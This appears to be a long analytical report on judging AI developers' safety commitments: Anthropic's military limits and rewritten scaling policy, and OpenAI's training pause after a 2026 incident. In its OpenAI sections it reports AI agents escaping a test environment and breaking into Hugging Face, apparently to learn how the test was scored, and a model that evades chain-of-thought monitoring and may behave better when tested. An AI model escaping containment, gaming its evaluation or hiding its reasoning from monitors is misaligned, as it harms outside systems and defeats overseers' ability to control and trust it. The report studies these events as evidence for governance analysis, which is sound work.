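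The war in Iran shows how much the two limits do not cover. It began on 28 February, the day after the blacklisting, while Claude was still in military systems. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reported that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped the US strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, a failure to heed warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

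Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei said a human makes the final decision in such strikes, and that he did not know what part Claude had played in this one, if any. His ignorance is believable, because Lin's order describes the limits on military use as purely contractual, and Anthropic can't see the department's prompts or enforce its policy by technical means. But this means Anthropic was defending restrictions whose violation it might never discover.

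If humans chose the target in Minab, the strike didn't break Anthropic's rule against autonomous weapons, even if Claude helped to prepare it. It would still be the kind of harm that a broad concern for safety is supposed to prevent. Amodei argued that current models are too unreliable to select targets alone. An unreliable model can also mislead a person who has to approve hundreds of targets in a day, and Anthropic's limits did not cover that risk.

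Anthropic could answer that withdrawing Claude suddenly would have endangered soldiers. Trump had also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out, so its continued cooperation is weak evidence of what it wanted. But before Trump made that threat, Amodei had already offered to keep supplying Claude for as long as necessary, and on 5 March he offered it at nominal cost. Techdirt's *Anthropic’s Statement To The ‘Department Of War’ Reads Like A Hostage Note* treated the March statement as grovelling. A simpler reading is that Anthropic supports most military uses of AI and opposes two, as it had always said.

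Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes the broader criticism that Anthropic has always worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about harm from today's products, and that it used a "veneer of safety" for marketing. The refusal is hard to square with the second claim, since a company that used safety only for marketing would normally give it up before losing billions. Her first claim fits the Iran case better, although both of Anthropic's limits covered uses already possible with existing technology.

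### Bans and misuse reports

Developers also enforce their rules against ordinary users. Anthropic and OpenAI ban accounts and publish reports about the fraudsters, hackers and propagandists they have caught. This helps the public but reveals little about a developer's priorities, because it is usually cheap. A developer that bans a criminal on a $20-a-month subscription loses $240 a year and avoids a possible scandal, so a company indifferent to the harm would do it too. xAI's lawsuit against a user accused of making child abuse material was more expensive, but it also supported xAI's defence in other cases.

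Developers choose which cases of misuse to describe, and they mostly describe the ones they stopped. Outsiders often find the others. Cybersecurity researchers, for example, reported that someone had used Claude to steal Mexican government data. The number of bans is also ambiguous, since a high figure could mean careful monitoring or a lot of abuse.

Enforcement says more about a developer's priorities when the customer is valuable. In his February statement, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If the figure is right, Anthropic lost more than the Pentagon agreement was worth. But the cutoff also kept Claude away from potential competitors and fitted Anthropic's campaign for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Amodei disclosed the figure while trying to persuade the Pentagon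 of his company's loyalty, and he didn't explain how Anthropic had calculated it.

A developer could make its enforcement record much better evidence by reporting how much revenue it lost from the customers it cut off, and how often it let a large customer stay after finding a serious violation. The second number would reveal more, but a developer has little reason to publish it.

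## A promise rewritten: Anthropic's pause commitment

On 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum, the company dropped the best-known promise in its safety framework. Since 2023 it had promised to stop training or releasing more powerful models whenever its safeguards fell behind. An outsider who counts the Pentagon refusal in Anthropic's favour has to decide how much this change counts against it. The timing is probably a coincidence, because Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic adviser who led the rewriting, had been pushing for the change for a year.

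### What Anthropic wrote in 2023, 2024 and 2026

Anthropic modelled its Responsible Scaling Policy on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic's models in 2023 were at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without help.

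In the first version, Anthropic (2023) tied its hands, in Fearon's terms, by promising to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it couldn't meet the safeguards for the next level. Staff would test a model each time its effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold, using tests designed to give early warning. If a test gave a warning and the safeguards weren't ready, training would stop while staff checked whether the test had been set too cautiously. If it hadn't, training would resume only once the safeguards were in place. Anthropic also promised to manage its "plans and finances to support a pause in model training".

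The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in response to other people's conduct only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing towards imminent global catastrophe. Even then, AI had to be able to help stop the danger, and Anthropic had to consult governments first. Ordinary competition did not qualify. In a footnote on measuring danger, Anthropic refused to treat the risk from rivals' models as part of the background, because doing so could start a "race to the bottom".

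Thirteen months later, Anthropic reversed that reasoning in another footnote. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still opened with a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But footnote 18 let the company lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. That developer no longer had to be a rogue state. Anthropic reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Anthropic also replaced its promise about finances with a commitment to write and rehearse procedures for pausing.

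Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the safeguards the company plans to adopt regardless of what its rivals do from those it recommends to the whole industry. The company wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| | Version 3.0, 24 February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Removed | The general commitment to pause, and Anthropic's own commitment to stronger security against theft by foreign states |
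| Kept | ASL-3 protections, including filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, and a yearly outside check on whether the company followed its procedures |
| Added | Risk Reports every three to six months, a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, and promises to delay models in two situations |

A Risk Report assesses the danger from all of Anthropic's released models and some internal ones, and gives the company's reasons for going ahead. The Roadmap goals are not "hard commitments", but Anthropic promises to grade its own progress toward them in public.

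Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model powerful enough to double the pace of AI progress. It will delay if it has such a model and a clear lead, or if every competitor with one has strong safeguards that Anthropic can't yet match. In both cases it would lose relatively little ground by waiting. The old promise also covered the case that outsiders worry about most, in which waiting lets a less careful rival get ahead.

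### Why pausing alone might not help

Anthropic's main argument is about total risk. If one developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The argument comes down to a subtraction:

change in total risk = increase in the risk from rivals − risk the pausing company removes

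Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic's models add two percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. If a pause led rivals to add three more points of risk, the total would rise by one point, but if it led them to add only one, the total would fall by one. Nobody can measure how rivals would respond, and a company that wants to keep going has an obvious reason to assume the higher figure.

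METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and helped to develop the idea of such policies, had already discussed the problem when Anthropic published the first version. In its announcement of the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) says it had hoped that governments would be ready to coordinate by the time models became very dangerous, but the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. It adds that some of the safeguards it had in mind for later levels looked impossible for one company to achieve. It cites the think tank RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

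Karnofsky also argues that the old policy would have made it harder for Anthropic to describe dangers honestly, because finding one could have required it to pause. Anthropic's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to have the required safeguards ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years. Staff would therefore have been under constant pressure to argue either that a model was below the threshold or that the safeguards were good enough.

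Anthropic's own test results left a lot of room for such pressure. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but a long laboratory trial didn't establish that the risk is high either. In May 2025 it chose caution and switched on its ASL-3 protections, which it had the means to do. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) recorded in its log of policy changes that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It decided that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold and kept only a higher one.

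That sequence fits Karnofsky's account of the incentives, but it also looks like a company moving a line as it got close to it. In Anthropic's favour, crossing the lower threshold would have required the company to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals, and the company had already chosen to publish a report on that risk for Opus 4.6.

The honesty argument is also uncomfortable for Anthropic because it amounts to an admission that staff at a company founded for safety might have slanted their findings to avoid a pause. The same argument would justify removing almost any expensive rule that depends on a company's own judgement. Anthropic could instead have let outsiders decide when a model has crossed a threshold. Karnofsky considers outside review promising but too untested to rely on yet.

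He is unusually open about the trade-off. He wants the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain", and he thinks a company that ignored business needs would soon stop being competitive. Critics pointed out that he also has a personal stake, because he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. That is a reason to check his reasoning, though it doesn't make the reasoning wrong.

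### Whether the promise was ever binding

Many critics were less upset by the new policy than by Anthropic's account of the old one. Karnofsky wrote that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal of such policies, and that he wished the first version had not so strongly implied a unilateral commitment. One critic replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. Others said people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky acknowledged there was probably some truth in this, but he was surprised how few specifics anyone had offered and couldn't recall hearing such assurances himself.

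Outsiders can check what Anthropic told the British government, though not private conversations. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's submission to that government on its safety practices, described the policy as something the company was "unilaterally adopting" and called the commitment to pause perhaps its most notable aspect. That description didn't mention rivals, so readers who took the promise to be unconditional understood it much as Anthropic had presented it.

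Williams and Freund reach a mixed verdict in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They published it through GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, but the views are their own. Their first reaction was rather negative, mainly because they think dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also think a real pause would have been a credible warning to governments, and they doubt that a Risk Report in which Anthropic admitted to high risk would have the same effect. Karnofsky answers that in the current political climate, a company that paused alone would look deluded and help its competitors raise money.

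Williams and Freund became more positive as they studied the policy. They had never thought a pause very likely, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also value the Risk Reports, particularly for covering internal models. But they point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. It could have promised a minimum number of staff for the Roadmap, or a board vote before releasing models above a certain level. These commitments would have been a fairly small burden, so competition is a weaker explanation for their absence than for the absence of a pause.

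They also argue that the old commitment was always conditional because of the escape clause. That is true of the 2024 version, although it stated the promise on the first page and the condition in a footnote. It is a stretch for the first version, whose exception would hardly ever have applied. Anthropic did reserve the right to amend the policy with its board's approval, as it has now done, but a right to change a promise is different from a condition within it. For its first 13 months, the promise was close to unconditional on paper.

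### Three explanations and what they predict

People draw at least three conclusions about Anthropic from all this, and each leads to different expectations about what it would do next.

| Explanation | What to expect after February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic values safety less than it said | It lets the new promises slip when they become a nuisance, publishes flattering reports and keeps moving its thresholds |
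| It values safety but changed its mind about what works | It puts effort into the new measures, publishes findings that embarrass it and seeks rules that bind everyone |
| It always meant the promise conditionally and oversold it | It behaves much as before and words its new promises more carefully |

Anthropic has published its Risk Reports on time, the first with version 3.0 and the second on 14 August, ten days before the six-month deadline. This is weak evidence of its priorities because, as Williams and Freund note, the reports' contents broadly match what California and the EU already expect developers to report to regulators.

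Anthropic's August disclosure is much better evidence. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap in the company's protections on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, reports that the gap lasted eleven months. Anthropic had overlooked these platforms in its first Risk Report. It now rates the risk its models posed in February as "low" instead of "very low", and wrote that the discovery suggests "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It thinks the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

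A company that wanted flattering reports would probably have left much of this out. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the reports, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) he wrote that he had been wrong, because Anthropic was revealing alarming things it didn't have to reveal. He added that this holds only if the company isn't silently omitting the worst. The lapse itself still counts against Anthropic. The main thing it promised in February was to keep the ASL-3 protections, which include the bioweapon filters, and at that moment the filters were off for part of its own operation. This looks like a failure of competence, since Anthropic apparently didn't know, though a company that gave the filters a higher priority might have checked sooner.

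Anthropic also sought outside review before its policy required it. METR (2026) examined the first report's section on automated AI research and wrote that, on the evidence in the original report alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had no remaining complaint about how Anthropic presented the evidence. Inviting such criticism fits the second explanation better than the first.

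The Roadmap has been a less demanding test so far. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), by 2 April the company had met its goals of starting two ambitious security research projects and writing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. A company with little interest in safety could have done both without much sacrifice. Another goal was to publish concrete proposals for regulation that becomes stricter as risks grow. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a framework proposing that governments require frontier developers to test for catastrophic risks and bring in outside evaluators. Its lobbying, which a later section covers, is a better test of how much it wants such rules.

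The evidence on thresholds is less favourable. By July, Anthropic had revised the new policy four times, as the list of changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) for 8 July shows:

- **2 April:** It clarified that it "would strongly consider pausing" even when the policy didn't require it, and reworded the threshold for automated AI research.
- **29 April:** It gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects much of its board, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.
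- **26 May:** It redefined the threshold for help with novel biological and chemical weapons, from "significantly" helping a capable team to replacing scarce world-class experts.
- **8 July:** It reworded the AI research threshold again, and stopped promising unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. At least 200 employees now receive them.

The changes of 29 April tightened the policy, but the July change to the threshold seems to loosen it. Anthropic explained that it wouldn't consider the threshold crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress steady. This is reasonable, because the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration. But the same threshold determines when outside review becomes compulsory and when the remaining promises to delay apply, so raising it postpones both.

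Anthropic had made similar changes before. In 2024, after finishing a round of tests three days late, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that the short interval had led to rushed work. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define each safety level before reaching the one below it. In May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 protections, it added to the kinds of insider whose theft its security did not have to prevent. Anthropic gave a plausible technical reason for each change, and most of the changes made the policy easier to comply with.

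On balance, the second and third explanations fit the record better than the first, and they are compatible with each other. Anthropic could have oversold a promise in 2023 and sincerely changed its mind later. But little that it has done under the new policy is known to have lost it a large customer or made it give up a major release, so there has not yet been a hard test of the first explanation. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, observes that the arrangement depends on trust because Anthropic can change the policy at any time. Karnofsky objects that Anthropic could hardly have made the revision at any time, since it took him a year of work, but the four revisions since then were evidently quicker.

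A much stronger test would come if Anthropic concluded that the risk from AI had become high. It has promised to acknowledge this even if its own models add little to it. If it wanted to carry on because rivals would anyway, its board and the trust would both have to approve the report. Outsiders would then see what it was willing to give up after admitting the danger.

### What a correct forecast proves

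In their 2024 argument about financial pressure, Hermle and Leicht predicted that companies would discard policies of this kind once they became inconvenient. They were largely right about the most demanding part of Anthropic's policy, though the less demanding parts survived. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause and careless ones race ahead, had "not yet arisen", so it dropped the promise before facing the full consequences of keeping it.

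Hermle and Leicht's reasoning applies to sincere and insincere companies alike, so their forecast doesn't reveal Anthropic's motive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an insincere company under this pressure would drop the promise 95% of the time and a sincere one 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, which would barely change anyone's view of the company's sincerity. The forecast's success should make people more confident that financial pressure shapes what developers do, and less willing to rely on any developer's voluntary promise when keeping it hasn't yet required a sacrifice.

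The forecast was also fairly easy to get right. "Inconvenient" sets no date or threshold, and observers can nearly always find some convenience that a company gained by revising a policy. A more demanding forecast would have specified which promises the company would keep.

### What rivals' frameworks allow

Anthropic's main competitors have also made room for one another's conduct. The 2025 versions of their frameworks did so in different ways.

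| Developer and date | When competitors' conduct matters | Limits on using the exception |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Its adoption of some safeguards may depend on whether others adopt similar ones | No fixed test |
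| Meta, February 2025 | It asks whether its model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so dangers already available elsewhere count for less | The limit is part of the definition of risk |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards | Confirm this rigorously, announce the change, avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk and stay more protective than the rival |

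OpenAI's exception has the strictest written conditions. OpenAI also kept its default requirements, including safeguards during development at Critical, its highest risk level, whereas Anthropic has since changed its default. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals didn't match them, but now starts with weaker ones and promises to raise them if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

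All four companies had some version of this clause within about six months, which suggests that competition explains more than any one company's character. Imitation may also explain part of it, since METR had recommended this kind of flexibility in 2023 and many developers modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Either way, a clause adopted by four very different companies is almost no evidence about the priorities of any one of them.

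Differences between companies under the same pressure are more useful evidence of their priorities. Anthropic went further than OpenAI in giving up its default, which counts against it. But Williams and Freund found no other leading developer that gave structured explanations of its decisions to proceed, as Anthropic does in its Risk Reports. Competition gave Anthropic a reason to drop the pause but no obvious reason to reveal in August that its bioweapon filters had been off.

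## Restraint under pressure: OpenAI's pause in training Astra

Less than six months after Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause, OpenAI paused some of its training. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI had never before paused AI development over safety. Any of three circumstances might have been reason enough: an embarrassing accident had just happened, politicians were watching, and OpenAI had a written rule about models as dangerous as the one it was about to release. So although the pause looks like the kind of expensive restraint that would set a careful developer apart, it may not show that OpenAI is one.

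### From the break-in to the release

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and four other services. The agents had been working together for months without OpenAI's staff noticing. METR, which investigated with OpenAI's cooperation, found that about 700 agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Hugging Face reported the break-in on 16 July and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July, according to Representative Casar's office, which demanded more information in August.

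OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, and then let work resume case by case. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that an upcoming model, Astra, had done so well in tests that the company could not rule out giving it the highest rating for cyberattack capability, "Critical". Astra had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new, stricter security requirements.

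OpenAI disclosed more on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. The company restarted that run on 28 August and confirmed on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that Astra was Critical. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

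The large run was for future versions of Astra, so holding it back until 28 August may have slowed OpenAI's research but didn't necessarily delay the September launch.

### What the rule required

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model counts as Critical for cyberattack if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards fit for a Critical model.

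So the halt lasts only until OpenAI has written down what the safeguards must be. A separate passage requires the safeguards to sufficiently reduce the risk while development continues. Forlini correctly says that the framework commits OpenAI to pause development once a model reaches the threshold, but omits how soon the pause could end.

OpenAI's pause was partial. Smaller training runs continued, as did some training and testing of Astra that already met the new security requirements. Whether this broke the rule depends partly on when the rule took effect.

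If the obligation to stop took effect on 7 August, when OpenAI could no longer rule out a Critical rating, all development of Astra should have stopped until a Critical standard existed. OpenAI could answer that it announced stricter controls that day. But on 18 August it wrote only that it had defined stronger requirements in the weeks since the break-in, so outsiders can't tell whether it had finished defining them by 7 August.

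If only a confirmed rating counts, the rule never required a halt, because OpenAI already considered its safeguards sufficient when it confirmed the rating on 1 September. In that case, OpenAI did more than it had promised.

The second reading is closer to the text. OpenAI required a halt for models that reach the threshold, but only extra safeguards and "extreme caution" for models that it forecasts will reach it. A developer could therefore avoid halting by delaying the rating. To its credit, OpenAI didn't do this in August. It restricted work on Astra as soon as it thought the rating possible.

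In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August, and two weeks later OpenAI rated Astra by the 2025 definition. The 2025 framework described safeguards for the lower "High" rating but no standard for Critical, so OpenAI had to decide quickly what would be safe enough for a Critical model when it already had one to sell.

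Outsiders had little to judge that decision by. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, called even the High standard "super vague" about how much assurance would be enough. Under the framework, an internal safety group advises, OpenAI's leadership decides and a board committee oversees the decision.

### What the pause cost

OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The only figure it gave was for monitoring, in which automated systems check what a model is doing and alert staff if something looks wrong. Monitoring takes roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, where inference means running a model rather than training it.

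That is much less than 20% of OpenAI's computing power. If a developer had 100 units of compute and used 40 of them for inference that it had to monitor, the monitoring would take 8 units, which is 20% of the inference compute but 8% of the total. The figure is also unrelated to the 20% of compute that OpenAI once pledged to its Superalignment team.

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the monitoring. If so, OpenAI pays for it out of its own margin. Customers can see whether prices rise, but not the overhead itself, which OpenAI says varies a lot between kinds of work.

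Other sacrifices are easier to check because they affect users. OpenAI warned that its safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, and at first it let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity. Anyone with an account can confirm the interruptions, and security firms know whether they had access. These restrictions presumably lost OpenAI some sales in a field where Astra was unusually strong.

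The cost of the delay is the hardest to establish. Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the timing of Astra's release was already unclear, so outsiders can't tell how late the model was. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had volunteered its plan to delay the release, which is some independent evidence that there was a delay. Astra launched 27 days after the first warning about it, but OpenAI would have spent part of that time on testing anyway. Without a planned release date and a weekly cost, outsiders can't estimate even the minimum that the delay cost OpenAI.

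Forlini reports outside estimates that investigating the break-in used between $4 million and $15 million of computing power. That is small for a company with a $20 billion chip contract, and OpenAI spent it to understand an accident, so it shouldn't count as a cost of restraint.

### Why OpenAI might have stopped

OpenAI says it followed its plan. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes the company's position as "we always said we would take action". A less flattering explanation is that any competent company would have stopped to repair systems that had just failed so badly. More cynically, OpenAI may have paused because investigations and bad publicity had made going ahead worse for the company than delaying.

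| Explanation | Length of the pause | Scope | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework worked | From the Critical warning until Critical safeguards exist | Astra and its successors | Prompt, with the rating and the reasons for it |
| Any competent company would have made repairs | From the break-in until the systems are fixed | Every model that can run code on the weak systems | Whatever customers and investigators need to know |
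| Delay was the cheaper course | As long as the attention lasts | Work that outsiders will hear about, but little that the next launch depends on | Early and prominent |

The dates are most useful for explaining the two-week pause. OpenAI hasn't said when it began, but on 18 August the company described it as already over, so it must have begun by about 4 August. OpenAI did not conclude that Astra might be Critical until the night of 6 August. Unless "two weeks" is very loose, the Critical rule can't have triggered that pause. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the same order, with strict controls on training following the break-in and the finding about Astra coming "soon after".

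The first measures were also broader than a rule about Critical models would have required, which is consistent with their being repairs. They covered every frontier model that could run code or reach the internet from the research systems. OpenAI later required the new monitoring in training and tests for any tool-using model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous flagship.

The framework better explains what happened from 7 August. OpenAI cited it within a day of reaching its conclusion, applied the strictest controls to Astra and other models for cyber work, and extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. But staff were already rebuilding the same systems because of the break-in. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". That may be true of the later safeguards, but in September the company wrote that it had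 paused training after the incident to strengthen its infrastructure.

OpenAI was under plenty of pressure. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that by 23 July the president's top technology adviser was monitoring the affair and members of Congress had proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" and compulsory security audits. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a second accident could have been ruinous.

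OpenAI announced the two-week pause only after it had finished, whereas a company that paused mainly for show would probably have announced it at the start. Such a company would also have had little reason to volunteer, as OpenAI did on 7 August, that its next model might be exceptionally dangerous. If scrutiny had made it easy for OpenAI to delay, the delay should have continued as long as the scrutiny did, but OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September while Congress was still asking questions. The pressure may well explain why OpenAI published so much about its new safeguards, but it explains the length of the pause less well.

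Anthropic is a rough comparison. In August it said publicly that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, although it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests. If those breaches were comparable to those by OpenAI's models, then not every competent company would have paused, and OpenAI deserves credit for restraint that Anthropic did not show. If they were much less serious, little can be inferred about either company from the comparison. Anthropic was also under less pressure, because its models' breaches had not set off a national scandal.

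Repairs best explain the two-week pause. The framework probably also contributed to the holds on Astra after 7 August, but nothing published so far separates its effect from that of the repairs.

### One cause, several signs

OpenAI paused training, built expensive safeguards, and warned the public about its own model. An outsider might count all three acts in its favor, but can't multiply their likelihood ratios as earlier sections did with separate pieces of evidence. Multiplying is correct only if the pieces are independent once we know what kind of company we are dealing with, and these are not, because all three stem from the break-in and the response to it.

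The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a safety-first company would respond seriously to an accident like this 90% of the time, and that other companies would do so 45% of the time, since they also face investigators and worried customers. Suppose also that a company that responds seriously has a 90% chance of doing each of the three things, and that a company that doesn't has a 10% chance of doing each.

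The chance that a safety-first company pauses is then (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1), or 82%. For other companies it is (0.45 × 0.9) + (0.55 × 0.1), or 46%. The likelihood ratio for the pause is therefore 82 ÷ 46, or about 1.8, and the safeguards and the warnings each have the same ratio. The table shows the error that results from multiplying the three ratios.

| What the outsider has seen | Ratio if multiplied as independent | Correct ratio |
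|---|---|---|
| The pause | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| The pause and the safeguards | 3.18 | 1.97 |
| The pause, the safeguards and the warnings | 5.66 | 2.00 |

Starting from even odds, the careless calculation gives an 85% chance that OpenAI puts safety first, while the correct one gives 67%. After the first sign, the others mostly confirm that OpenAI responded seriously, which the outsider had already largely worked out. However many signs of the response appear, the likelihood ratio can't rise above 0.9 ÷ 0.45, or 2. If OpenAI's new support for state AI rules, which the next section covers, also grew out of the summer's events, the same limit applies even when that support is counted.

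The break-in is evidence against the view that OpenAI puts safety first. OpenAI admitted that before July it had monitored mainly the work it considered riskiest, not every run in which models used tools. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that watching agents' logs closely is "101 of agent monitoring". If such an accident is half as likely at a safety-first company as at others, it has a likelihood ratio of 0.5. Multiplying that by 2 for the response gives 1, which leaves the outsider at the even odds they started with.

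OpenAI's response is still some evidence in its favour, since a company that had dismissed the break-in would look much worse. To judge OpenAI even more favourably, an outsider would need to see actions that the break-in doesn't explain.

The closest thing so far to independent evidence of restraint came in late September, when OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Parks (2026), in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*, quotes the company's reason, that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation. This was a separate decision about a different model, and OpenAI could have blamed an ordinary delay. The evidence is still not fully independent, because agents exceeding their authority had embarrassed OpenAI in July and a repeat would have been especially damaging. OpenAI also still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and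 was introducing always-on agents powered by that model the same week.

### A model that is harder to watch

Much of the new monitoring relies on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI disclosed on launch day, in its *Safety overview* (2026), that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor this way than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to write down incriminating reasoning, and it escaped notice in some tests where staff told it to.

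Six days later, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, raised the issue in a published letter (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). He accused OpenAI of appearing to put "performance and profit" ahead of public safety, and asked why it had released a model it knew was better at escaping oversight. He cited warnings from safety researchers that technical changes in Astra could make an investigation like the one in July harder to repeat. Citing The New York Times, he also alleged that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the outside investigation and let METR and another research group, Redwood, see data from only one week. He asked when OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had heard about the breaches and whether the company had ever rejected its recommendations.

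OpenAI's public reply that week was to two other senators, Josh Hawley and Chris Van Hollen, who had sent their own demands. A spokesperson said the company had conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). That doesn't answer Blumenthal's charge about the terms of the audit. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* reports that OpenAI had already told members of the House it was building "automated shutdown capabilities". Casar called its answer to him insufficient because it didn't include the agents' logs. OpenAI could reasonably refuse to publish logs that might teach people to break into systems, but that risk is a weaker reason for withholding them from auditors who have agreed to confidentiality.

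OpenAI justifies releasing Astra by arguing that it behaves better than Sol, so there is less misbehavior to hide. In a test based on the July incident, with the production safeguards off, Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of trials and Astra never did. On 9 September, the date of Blumenthal's letter, OpenAI amended the system card to explain how this test related to Astra's training and to caution that the lack of failures doesn't prove the model is reliable. That caution matters because a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better in tests than elsewhere.

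OpenAI had foreseen the problem in its 2025 framework. One "potential response" it listed for a High or Critical model that can undermine its safeguards was to require a case for safety that holds up despite that ability. With Astra, OpenAI relied first on the model's good behaviour and second on monitoring, which it admitted had become weaker. It apparently preferred launching a more capable and better-behaved model to waiting for one that was easier to monitor. But OpenAI may not have known how to build an easier-to-monitor model in any reasonable time, in which case the choice is weaker evidence of its priorities.

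The next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, came on 17 November, the day after California sued OpenAI over the break-in. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how the outside group received the model on 26 October and reported that one layer of the model's biological safeguards rarely worked in a particular test. OpenAI supplied a corrected version that refused every request in that test, and SecureBio delivered its final report four days before the launch. Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout. Fixing the fault probably took little effort, but OpenAI had to give outsiders access early enough to find it.

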